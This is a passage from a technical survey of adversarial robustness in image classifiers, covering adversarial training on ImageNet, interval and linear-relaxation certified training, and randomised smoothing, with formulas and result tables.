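These images have captions instead of class labels. To use them, the researchers relied on CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. They kept the text network fixed and trained the image network on attacked pictures. For picture i, with image vector h_i^I and caption vector h_i^T, one half of the loss is

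$$-\log\frac{\exp(h_i^I\cdot h_i^T/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h_i^I\cdot h_j^T/\tau)}$$

where j runs over all the captions in the batch and τ is a learned constant. This is ordinary cross-entropy with captions in place of classes. The attacker changes the picture so that its vector fits its own caption worse than the others. The other half of the loss does the same in reverse, matching each caption to the pictures.

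To keep the computation manageable, they split training into a long stage that uses little computation per image and a short stage that uses more. By default, the first stage uses images of 112 × 112 pixels and a single attack step, and the second uses 224 × 224 pixels and three steps. Each image in the first stage takes about an eighth of the computation, because it has a quarter of the pixels and needs half as many passes through the network.

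They tested these savings on a smaller transformer trained on ImageNet alone. Shrinking the images in the first stage lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%, and using one attack step instead of three in that stage made no difference. Without the second stage, accuracy was only 39.3%. One attack step seems to be enough for most of the training, provided that training ends with a stronger attack.

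That smaller network scored 52.5%, more than 18 points below the final network's 71.0%, even though the final network faced AutoAttack, a stronger test. The gap gives a rough idea of what scale added, but network size, the number of photographs and the length of training all grew together, so their effects cannot be separated. Among the largest networks, size alone probably contributed little. The next smaller transformer, trained on the same images, reached 69.8%, and both networks had 83.9% clean accuracy, according to the results Wang and colleagues published with the code. AutoAttack ran on 5,000 test images, so each of its scores could be off by about 1.3 points through chance alone.

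The network that scored 71.0% was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also had 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of length 2 and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks of size 75.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) extends the use of text by building adversarial attacks into CLIP training itself, and then into the training that teaches a language model to answer questions about images. It claims state-of-the-art robustness for vision-language models while keeping them broadly useful. These models do more than choose among 1,000 classes, so their results do not belong in the same ranking as those of the networks above.

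### The leaderboard in 2026

The 30 RobustBench networks in Bunzel's July 2026 count average 73.12% accuracy on clean images and 46.69% under AutoAttack at 4/255, below the best single result of 71.0%. The newest of the 30 dates from 2024. The 71.0% network is not among them, so its score comes from its developers' own run of the standard test.

The highest entry on the list, a MeanSparse network, has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. MeanSparse's apparent gains on CIFAR-10 disappeared under a tailored attack, and its 2.5-point lead here over the earlier record of 59.6% could easily disappear in the same way.

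Recent progress without more data or larger networks has been slow. *Generalist++*, which combines ordinary and adversarial training, raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy at 4/255 from 64.02% to 65.48% and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.92 points. It says that few groups work on adversarial training at this scale because the training requires so much computation.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 compared

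The best robust accuracies on the two datasets are close, but the tests behind them are very different.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Radius ε | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Greatest Euclidean length of a change | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Images used by the best network | 300 million synthetic, plus CIFAR-10 | about 1.3 billion real, plus ImageNet |
| Average on the leaderboard, clean | 87.49% | 73.12% |
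| Average on the leaderboard, robust | 53.44% | 46.69% |
| Best network, clean | 93.68% | 83.9% |
| Best network, robust | 73.71% | 71.0% |

ImageNet's larger number of classes makes it harder even without an attack. This can be allowed for by comparing the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. For the best networks, this share is about 79% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on ImageNet. For the leaderboard averages, it is 61% and 64%. ImageNet networks do slightly better by this measure, but the attacks on them use half the perturbation radius.

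The larger images complicate the comparison further. An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many pixel values, so a change within the smaller radius can still have 3.5 times the Euclidean length. But the Euclidean length of the image is also about seven times as great, so the largest allowed change is about half as big relative to the image.

A comparison at 8/255 would be fairer, but few results are available. Kurakin and colleagues measured 3.0% accuracy at that radius, using a training method that never worked against iterative attacks. Xie and colleagues' denoising network reached 42.6% accuracy at twice that radius, but only against targeted attacks.

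Results for the training methods that use less compute give some indication of how the 2024 network would do in an untargeted test. When the radius doubled from 2/255 to 4/255, with a new network trained for each, robust accuracy fell by about 12 points for the "free" method and 13 for the one-step method. A similar loss would put the 2024 network at 58% or 59% at 8/255, about 15 points below the CIFAR-10 record. This is only a rough guess, because those networks were far smaller and accuracy may fall faster at larger radii.

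## Provable bounds from intervals and linear relaxations

The best robust accuracies so far, 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 71.0% on ImageNet, were measured by running attacks, so a better attack could lower both. Proving robustness requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and a bound below ln 2 certifies the image. Exact solvers work only for small networks.

Faster methods replace the set of outputs an attacker can reach with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If every point in the larger set gives the correct label, the image is certified. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the attacker may be unable to reach the points that give a wrong label.

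The upper bound can also replace PGD in training. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) argue in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that this is safer. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training can drift towards parameters whose loss looks low only because the attack fails to find the worst change. One-step adversarial training collapses in this way. A loose upper bound makes the loss look higher than it is, so training tends to avoid parameters for which the bound is loose.

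### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit in the network, one layer at a time. Under an ℓ∞ attack, each pixel value starts with an interval from x − ε to x + ε. If μ is the list of interval centres and r the list of their half-widths, a layer that computes Wz + b turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. The whole calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network.

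For a single layer, r′ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is exact for a linear classifier. The bounds become loose from the next layer on, because interval arithmetic treats units as independent even when they depend on the same pixels.

Consider a network with two inputs, 0.5 and 0.3, that can each change by up to ε = 0.1, and two identical units that both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The sum has centre 0.8 and half-width 0.2, so each unit's output lies between 0.6 and 1.0. If the network outputs the first unit minus the second, the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic adds the two half-widths, so it gives a range of −0.4 to 0.4. The output could reach 0.4 only if x₁ + x₂ were 1.0 for one unit and 0.6 for the other at the same time, which is impossible.

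The intervals for the class scores at the network's output can prove that the predicted label won't change. Suppose the correct class scores between 2.0 and 3.0 and the only other class scores between 0.5 and 1.5. Even in the worst case, the correct class wins by 2.0 to 1.5. The cross-entropy at those two scores is 0.47, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss and can serve as a training loss.

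In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues tighten this last step by bounding the difference between two scores directly. Suppose the correct score is 2h and the rival's is h, with h between 1 and 2. The separate intervals are 2 to 4 and 1 to 2, which meet at 2 and so leave a tie possible. But the difference is h, so the correct label leads by at least 1.

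Interval bounds get much looser with depth. If each unit has 27 inputs (a 3 × 3 patch in three colours) and weights of plus or minus 0.2, each layer multiplies the half-width by 27 × 0.2 = 5.4, so seven layers would multiply it by more than 130,000 if every unit stayed active. Independent signals of random sign grow by a factor of only 0.2 × √27, or about 1.04, per layer. The bounds are therefore useless for a network with ordinary weights, and training has to find quite different weights before intervals can certify anything.

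### Linear relaxation of a ReLU

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, keep more of the connections between units by using linear inequalities. As in exact verification, a ReLU needs no approximation if its input s has the same sign throughout the ball. If s can lie anywhere between a negative l and a positive u, the method allows any output z that satisfies

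$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge s, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l}$$

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains every possible pair of s and z.

In the example above, both units always receive a positive input, so the method treats each as x₁ + x₂ and finds that their difference is exactly 0. If both units instead compute ReLU(s) with s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.8, then s runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and the method requires only that each output z lie between max(0, s) and 0.5(s + 0.2). At s = 0, each z can separately take any value from 0 to 0.1, so the bound on the difference is −0.1 to 0.1. Intervals would give −0.2 to 0.2, and the true difference is still 0.

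Finding the smallest lead of the correct label under all these inequalities is a linear program. Solving one for every image and every wrong label would be too slow for training, so Wong and Kolter use duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a companion maximisation problem, and any permitted solution of the companion gives a proven lower bound on the true minimum, though not necessarily the tightest. They obtain such a solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, which multiplies the signal by u/(u − l) at each undecided ReLU.

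The method also needs l and u for every unit. It computes them layer by layer in the same way. This takes one pass for each input value and one for each undecided unit, so the method scales badly to large images.

The same bound works on images whose true label is unknown. If the network's prediction provably stays the same throughout the ball around an incoming image, that image cannot be a misclassified perturbation of one that the network classifies correctly. A system that flagged every image without such a proof would therefore miss no attack within the radius. With Wong and Kolter's MNIST network at ε = 0.1, it would flag at most 5.8% of unaltered digits. Later networks certify far fewer photographs, so it would flag a large share of harmless ones.

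Raghunathan and colleagues used a different bound for networks with one hidden layer, based on the fact that a score can change by at most ε times the largest sum of absolute gradients anywhere in the ball. To bound that sum, they let every hidden unit switch on or off independently, even in combinations that no image produces, and relaxed the result to a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices. The calculation depends only on the weights, so it needs to run only once per network. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later extended the approach to ReLU networks of any depth. The extended method gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained with it in mind.

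### Certified training from digits to photographs

The table shows early results for networks trained on these bounds.

| Bound used in training | Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite, one hidden layer | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.8% | 65% |
| Linear relaxation | MNIST, 0.1 | 98.20% | 94.18% |
| Linear relaxation, larger network | MNIST, 0.1 | 98.92% | 96.33% |
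| Intervals | MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% | 97.77% |
| Linear relaxation, ResNet | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.28% | 53.89% |
| Linear relaxation, ResNet | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.67% | 21.78% |
| Intervals | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 15.96% | 6.13% |

The MNIST results for the semidefinite bound and the linear relaxation are not directly comparable, because the linear method could use a deeper, convolutional network. On the smaller networks both methods could handle, Wong and Kolter's linear method certified more digits, but its networks classified fewer unperturbed digits correctly.

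Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, extended the linear relaxation to CIFAR-10. They estimated the terms of the bound that were slowest to compute from a small number of random vectors, so computation grew linearly with the number of hidden units instead of quadratically. They used these estimates only for training and calculated the certified accuracies from the exact bound.

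Their training left some of the networks' capacity unused. The bound penalises large weights, more heavily as ε grows, so many filters shrank to zero. At 8/255, a larger convolutional network certified only 16.6% of test images, compared with 20.8% for a smaller one. They therefore built cascades, in which each new network is trained only on the images that the earlier ones cannot certify. A cascade of ResNets certified 63.59% at 2/255 and 29.05% at 8/255, but at 2/255 its clean accuracy fell to 64.07%, four points below that of the single network.

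Gowal and colleagues showed that plain intervals could do better than the linear relaxation at the larger radius. Their loss combines ordinary cross-entropy with the interval bound. Training starts with only the cross-entropy and ε = 0, then slowly increases the bound's weight to one half and ε to its target. The method does not work well without the gradual increase in ε. On CIFAR-10, the resulting networks certified 32.04% of test images at 8/255. At 2/255 they certified 50.02%, but the linear relaxation still did better there.

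They also trained the first network with a useful ℓ∞ proof on ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At a radius of only one grey level, it was certified on 6.13% of images, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but its clean accuracy was only 15.96%. A PGD-trained network in the same comparison reached 48.48% on clean images and 29.97% under PGD attack, but had no proof.

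### Why looser bounds can train better networks

A tight bound matters most when the network is already fixed, because training can change a network until a loose bound becomes tight. Gowal and colleagues checked this by running a much slower verification procedure, which used an exact solver wherever time allowed, on their finished networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.56% of images and the slower procedure certified 32.04%, so better verification could add almost nothing. At 2/255, the difference was larger (44.12% against 50.02%).

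Intervals also have the advantage of speed. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds with intervals, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD and two minutes with the linear relaxation. The time saved can go into larger networks and more careful tuning.

A tighter bound can also be harder to minimise. Mao and colleagues, who built the CTBench benchmark, cite earlier work that attributes this to loss surfaces that are less smooth, have jumps, or are too sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Suppose a method replaces the lower side of the triangle with a single line, and keeps the area small by choosing z ≥ 0 when u < −l and z ≥ s otherwise. With l = −0.2, raising u from 0.199 to 0.201 changes the lower bound at s = −0.2 from 0 to −0.2. A tiny change in the weights can cause this jump, and the gradient does not reflect it. The interval for the same unit only grows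 from [0, 0.199] to [0, 0.201].

CROWN-IBP combines the two approaches, using intervals for the inner layers and a linear relaxation only for the final scores. In the CTBench results below, it does clearly worse than intervals alone on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but slightly better at 2/255, so a tighter bound is not always a disadvantage.

### Training on bounds that are not valid

Training with interval bounds makes the network less accurate, because it must also keep the bounds narrow. Newer methods relax this constraint by training on an estimate of the worst-case loss that may be too low. Such an estimate is unsound, meaning that it cannot be used as a proof, but the final certificate is still valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network with valid bounds.

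SABR (Müller and colleagues, 2023) first runs PGD to find a damaging change, then computes intervals only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) mixes the losses from PGD and from intervals:

$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}} + \tau\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

PGD's loss is at or below the true worst case and the interval loss is at or above it, so a weighted average of the two can come close to the true value. If PGD finds a loss of 0.5, intervals give 2.5, and the true maximum is 0.9, then putting a weight of τ = 0.2 on the interval loss gives 0.9. Nobody knows the true maximum in practice, so researchers choose τ by experiment.

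Mao and colleagues tested these methods with the same seven-layer convolutional network, the same verifier and carefully tuned settings. The verifier combines relaxations with branch and bound, which splits an undecided case in two, one with a given ReLU on and the other with it off. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
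|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.94 / 98.21 | 99.08 / 98.40 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

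(TinyImageNet is a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes.)

### How much of the progress came from tuning

Papers on new training methods had usually compared their results with numbers copied from older papers, which had used different verifiers and less tuning. Mao and colleagues also found mistakes in published code for batch normalisation. In some programs, the averages used for rescaling changed partway through a training step, so different parts of the loss effectively came from different networks. The researchers corrected this, added a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting, and retrained every method.

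Plain IBP improved more than most newer methods did. The table shows the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP minus that of IBP, in percentage points.

| Dataset and radius | Published figures | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

Mao and colleagues summarise this as a sharp drop in the advantage claimed for newer methods. That is accurate for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, where the remaining differences are too small to matter. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the newer methods kept most of their advantage. MTL-IBP also has nearly six points more clean accuracy than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though both certify about the same number of images.

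The small differences at 8/255 suggest that these methods have all reached a similar limit. The networks also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, six certified training methods all failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test digits. If the methods failed independently, the expected overlap would be close to zero. Mao and colleagues infer that some images are inherently harder, but all six methods rely on intervals, so the cause could also be a shared weakness.

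### Generated images

Generated images raised accuracy under attack by nearly 14 points for one CIFAR-10 architecture. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tested whether such images help certified training as much. They used up to ten million images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set.

Their best ℓ∞ result came from SortNet, which does not use interval training. Its design limits how fast the output can change with the input, so if one label's score leads by enough, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. Trained with generated images, SortNet classified 54.75% of clean test images correctly and certified 41.78% at 8/255, compared with the previous best of 40.39%.

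This 1.39-point gain is small, since Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration only once and estimate that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can change a result by 0.5 to 1 point. The effect is clearer within one architecture, where the same SortNet without dropout went from 36.50% to 41.78%. Dropout had been limiting overfitting, and generated images made it unnecessary.

Certified accuracy stopped benefiting from extra generated images sooner than adversarial training had. SortNet reached 41.76% with one million generated images, and using ten million added only 0.02 points. In adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues had gained about 2.5 points by going from one million to 100 million. Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose as the gap between training and test accuracy shrank. A million images nearly closed that gap, so more images could add little.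 They also saw almost no robust overfitting, with certified accuracy never falling by more than half a point after its peak.

With the interval training method MTL-IBP, adding 100,000 generated images lowered certified accuracy from 35.08% to 32.04%, and adding five million lowered it to zero. Clean accuracy meanwhile rose from 53.69% to 94.60%. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data.

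The evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. Half of the MTL-IBP loss in these runs came from PGD, so a network properly trained on that loss at 8/255 should resist PGD on at least some images. Yet PGD quickly found counterexamples for the networks with zero certified accuracy, and their clean accuracy was typical of ordinary training. More likely, something in the training schedule kept the attack radius or the robust loss from taking full effect when the dataset grew. Some of the other verification runs were also unfinished. It therefore remains unclear whether interval training can use more images.

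### What relaxations cannot prove

Better training cannot remove every weakness of these bounds. For x and y between 0 and 1, a ReLU network can compute the larger of the two as y + z, where z = ReLU(x − y). This output is at most 1. Interval bounds allow y and z to each reach 1, so they give an upper bound of 2. The triangle relaxation gives z ≤ 0.5(x − y + 1), so y + z is at most 0.5(x + y + 1), which can reach 1.5.

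A different network for the same function might get a tighter bound, but this has limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that, for any network that classifies just three points, intervals fail to prove some true statement about those points. They also proved that, for any radius below 1, there are sets of points at least 2 apart that no network with one hidden layer can classify with an interval proof of robustness at that radius. A robust classifier does exist for these points, by the nearest-class argument of Yang and colleagues, so the obstacle is the proof method.

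Baader and colleagues showed in 2024 that tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions of one variable. But even the triangle, the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, cannot give exact bounds for simple functions of several variables, such as the maximum, whichever ReLU network computes them. Classifiers can still be proved robust without exact bounds, because the proof only has to show that the correct label keeps the highest score. A loose bound is enough if that score is far above the others.

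Salman and colleagues (2019) tested the tightest bounds possible when each unit is relaxed separately. They spent more than 22 years of processor time solving the relaxed problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The results were not much better than those of faster, looser methods, and a large gap remained between the accuracy they could guarantee and accuracy under PGD. This finding is experimental and has not been proved for all networks. Branch and bound, and relaxations that treat several units together, can give tighter bounds but need more computation.

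### The gap on CIFAR-10

At 8/255, the highest certified accuracy among these results is 41.78%. The highest accuracy under attack on the RobustBench leaderboard is about 32 points higher, at 73.71%, but it comes from a very different network.

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network, PGD training | 78.71% | 35.93% | none of the first ten images |
| Seven-layer network, MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
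| SortNet with generated images | 54.75% | – | 41.78% |
| RobustBench record, 94 layers | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

In the two seven-layer networks from Mao and colleagues, certified training gives lower clean accuracy than plain PGD training but almost the same accuracy under attack, though a better adversarial training method reached 42.48% under attack with the same architecture. On the MTL-IBP network, accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy by only 0.61 points, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most that much.

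Most of the 32-point gap comes from the much larger networks and training sets that adversarial training can use. Interval errors grow quickly with depth, and verification takes too long on large networks. The record network's true worst-case accuracy is probably well above 41.78%, but nobody has proved that. SortNet's figure is proven, so no future attack within the radius can push its accuracy below it.

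Progress towards larger photographs has been slower still. The largest images in the 2025 CTBench comparison are 64 × 64 pixels, the same size Gowal and colleagues used in 2018, and the radius is still 1/255. An ordinary ImageNet crop has about 12 times as many pixel values, and the usual radius for ImageNet is four times as large. Certified accuracy of 27.73% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, improves on the early results but is far from a guarantee for ordinary photographs.

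### A guarantee on the average loss

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) instead bounded the average loss over the whole population of images. Their attacker may move any image by any amount, as long as the average squared Euclidean length of the changes is at most ρ. This allows every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the original. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

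For any γ > 0, the average loss under every such attack is at most

$$\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y) - \gamma\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2\big\}\Big]$$

The bound follows because, for each image, the loss at x′ is at most the maximum in the brackets plus γ times the squared length of the change, and those squared lengths average at most ρ. Training minimises the bracketed term over the training images. Under suitable assumptions, the bound also holds for new images from the same distribution, with an extra error term that shrinks as the training set grows. The interval and linear bounds must be computed on each new image before they guarantee anything about it.

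The bound is valid only if the maximum in the brackets is computed exactly, which is possible when the loss is smooth enough. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance in image space, and γ is larger than K/2, subtracting the squared distance outweighs any upward curvature in the loss. The expression then has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. ReLU networks have kinks where no finite K exists, so the method needs smooth activation functions.

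A large γ also restricts the guarantee to small changes. If K were 20, γ would have to be above 10, and the term γρ alone would exceed ln 2 once ρ passed 0.07. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of 3.0. Allowing such a change on every image would add more than 30 to the bound, making it too loose to guarantee any accuracy. A smaller γ brings back the problem of a loss with many peaks, where gradient ascent may miss the highest one.

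A certificate for a small budget still gives little protection to any particular image. With ρ = 0.03, the attacker can leave 99% of CIFAR-10 images alone and change every pixel value of the remaining 1% by the full 8/255. Wong and Kolter note that it is unclear how to turn this kind of certificate into one for the usual attacks, which limit the change to each image separately.

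## Randomised smoothing on ImageNet

Interval and linear bounds have so far worked only for small networks and small photographs. Randomised smoothing can certify a network of any size because it needs only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change to the image must be before it can change that label.

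Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a weaker guarantee for the same procedure and trained the first certified classifier for full-size ImageNet photographs. It certified 16% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and Cohen and colleagues raised this to 49%.

### The radius formula

Let f be the network, called the base classifier, and g the classifier that takes the vote:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

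The noise η is an independent normal number for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for every change with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A, the radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

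Cohen and colleagues prove the formula by finding the worst network that fits the vote. With two classes, the argument goes like this:

1. The noisy copies of an image x form a cloud around it. If an attacker changes x by δ, the cloud moves by δ.
2. The network labels 90% of the original cloud correctly. It does worst on the moved cloud if the points it gets right are common in the original cloud and rare in the moved one.
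3. How much more common a point is in one cloud than in the other depends only on its position along the direction of δ. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
4. For that network, the correct label's probability on the changed image is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). The vote stays correct as long as this is above one half, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the example, a change of length 0.3 could lower the correct label's share from 90% to 75%, a change of 0.64 to 50%, and a change of 1 to 24%.

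Nobody can prove a radius larger than R from the vote alone, because the flat-boundary network would produce the same vote and fails just outside R. For other networks, the formula can greatly underestimate the true radius. Suppose each image is a single number, σ is 1, and the network answers "dog" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "cat" everywhere else. At 0, 54% of the noisy copies fall in the "cat" region, which gives a radius of 0.1. But the vote is "cat" at every other point too, so no change to the image, however large, can change the result.

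### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the vote, and the network underneath may still be easy to fool. It assumes an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, which nobody can compute, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 copies to guess the most common label, then label 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower limit for p_A. This limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. About 90,300 votes for that label out of 100,000 are enough to establish p_A ≥ 0.9.

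Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound for p_A is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, so a noise level of 0.25 cannot certify a radius of 1.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, so Cohen and colleagues tested only 500. With a sample that small, their percentages could be off by more than four points through chance alone. Classifying a photograph without certifying it needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, the classifier took 0.15 seconds per photograph, was right on 65% of test images and abstained on 12% because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it took 15 seconds, was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

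An attacker can exploit these abstentions with a change slightly smaller than R. Such a change cannot make another label win the ideal vote, but it can make the vote so close that the sampled version often gives no answer. Using the formula to certify a smaller radius would rule this out, because the winning label keeps a clear lead within that radius.

### Adversarial training of the vote

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 × 224 colour photograph has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the radius of 0.64. Ordinary networks are not trained on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on photographs with added noise.

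Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added robust optimisation. They put the smoothed classifier into the min-max problem in place of the network. If F(x)_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F(x+\delta+\eta)_y\big]$$

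"Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers" (Salman et al., 2019) applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. It approximates the network's average output under Gaussian noise with a few noisy copies of each image, attacks that approximation with projected gradient descent (PGD), and trains the network on noisy versions of the attacked image.

Taking the average before the logarithm matters. Suppose one change gives the correct label probabilities of 0.98 and 0.0001 on two noisy copies, and another gives it 0.3 on both. The second weakens the vote for the correct label more, since it lowers the average probability to 0.3 instead of 0.49. Averaging the two copies' losses would give the first change the higher score (4.6 against 1.2), because a single very bad copy dominates the average. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack of this kind and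 found it ineffective.

If PGD misses the worst change, the trained network may be less robust, but the certificate stays valid because it depends only on the vote. Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training of the base network, which gave clearly lower certified accuracy.

### Removing the noise first

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, needed no new training. They denoised each noisy copy with a published diffusion model, then passed the result to a published classifier. The radius formula assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so the two models together can serve as f. Unlike diffusion purification, which also combines a diffusion model with a classifier, this method comes with a proof of robustness.

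A diffusion model expects an image mixed with noise in the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

where η has standard deviation 1 and α_t falls as the step number t rises. Multiplying the noisy copy by √α_t gives this form if σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t. The model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1.0, and the matching step is the one with α_t = 0.5.

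Carlini and colleagues ran the model only once per copy, although generating a picture normally takes hundreds of steps. A single pass gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, whereas the full process adds fresh noise at every step and fills in sharp details that may belong to another class. Training the denoiser on many noise levels helps even when it runs only once. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier was 72.3% accurate on images denoised by a standard diffusion model, but 60.1% accurate on images denoised by a model trained only at that noise level.

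The method needs a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image for the two models together. At that rate, the 10,000 copies needed for one certificate would take about four hours.

### Certified accuracy at each radius

An ℓ2 change of length 1 can alter 100 pixel values by about 25 grey levels each, or 1,000 values by about 8. On ImageNet, the three methods certified the following shares of test images.

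| Method | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 56% | 38% | 28% | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At a radius of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% and Carlini and colleagues 54.3%. (The 20% for Salman and colleagues comes from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues.)

No single classifier achieves all the figures in a row, because each figure uses the noise level that works best at that radius. With σ = 0.25, the diffusion method has 82.8% clean accuracy and certifies 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, but none at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it certifies 13.1% at a radius of 3.0, but clean accuracy falls to 60.0%.

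Carlini and colleagues claim the best results on ImageNet up to a radius of 2. Their own comparison supports this only at 0.5 and 1.0. Another method, DRT, scores slightly higher than theirs at 1.5 (39.8%) and 2.0 (30.4%), and leads by ten percentage points at 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model adds content that was not in the image when the noise is heavy. Their use of fewer noisy samples per image probably contributes too. At σ = 1.0 with the usual 0.1% error, certifying a radius of 3.0 allows only three of their 10,000 samples to get a different label, compared with about 100 of the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used.

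The CIFAR-10 results cover smaller radii.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Salman and colleagues | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| The same, best result with extra images | 81% | 63% | 52% | 40% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, classifier fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

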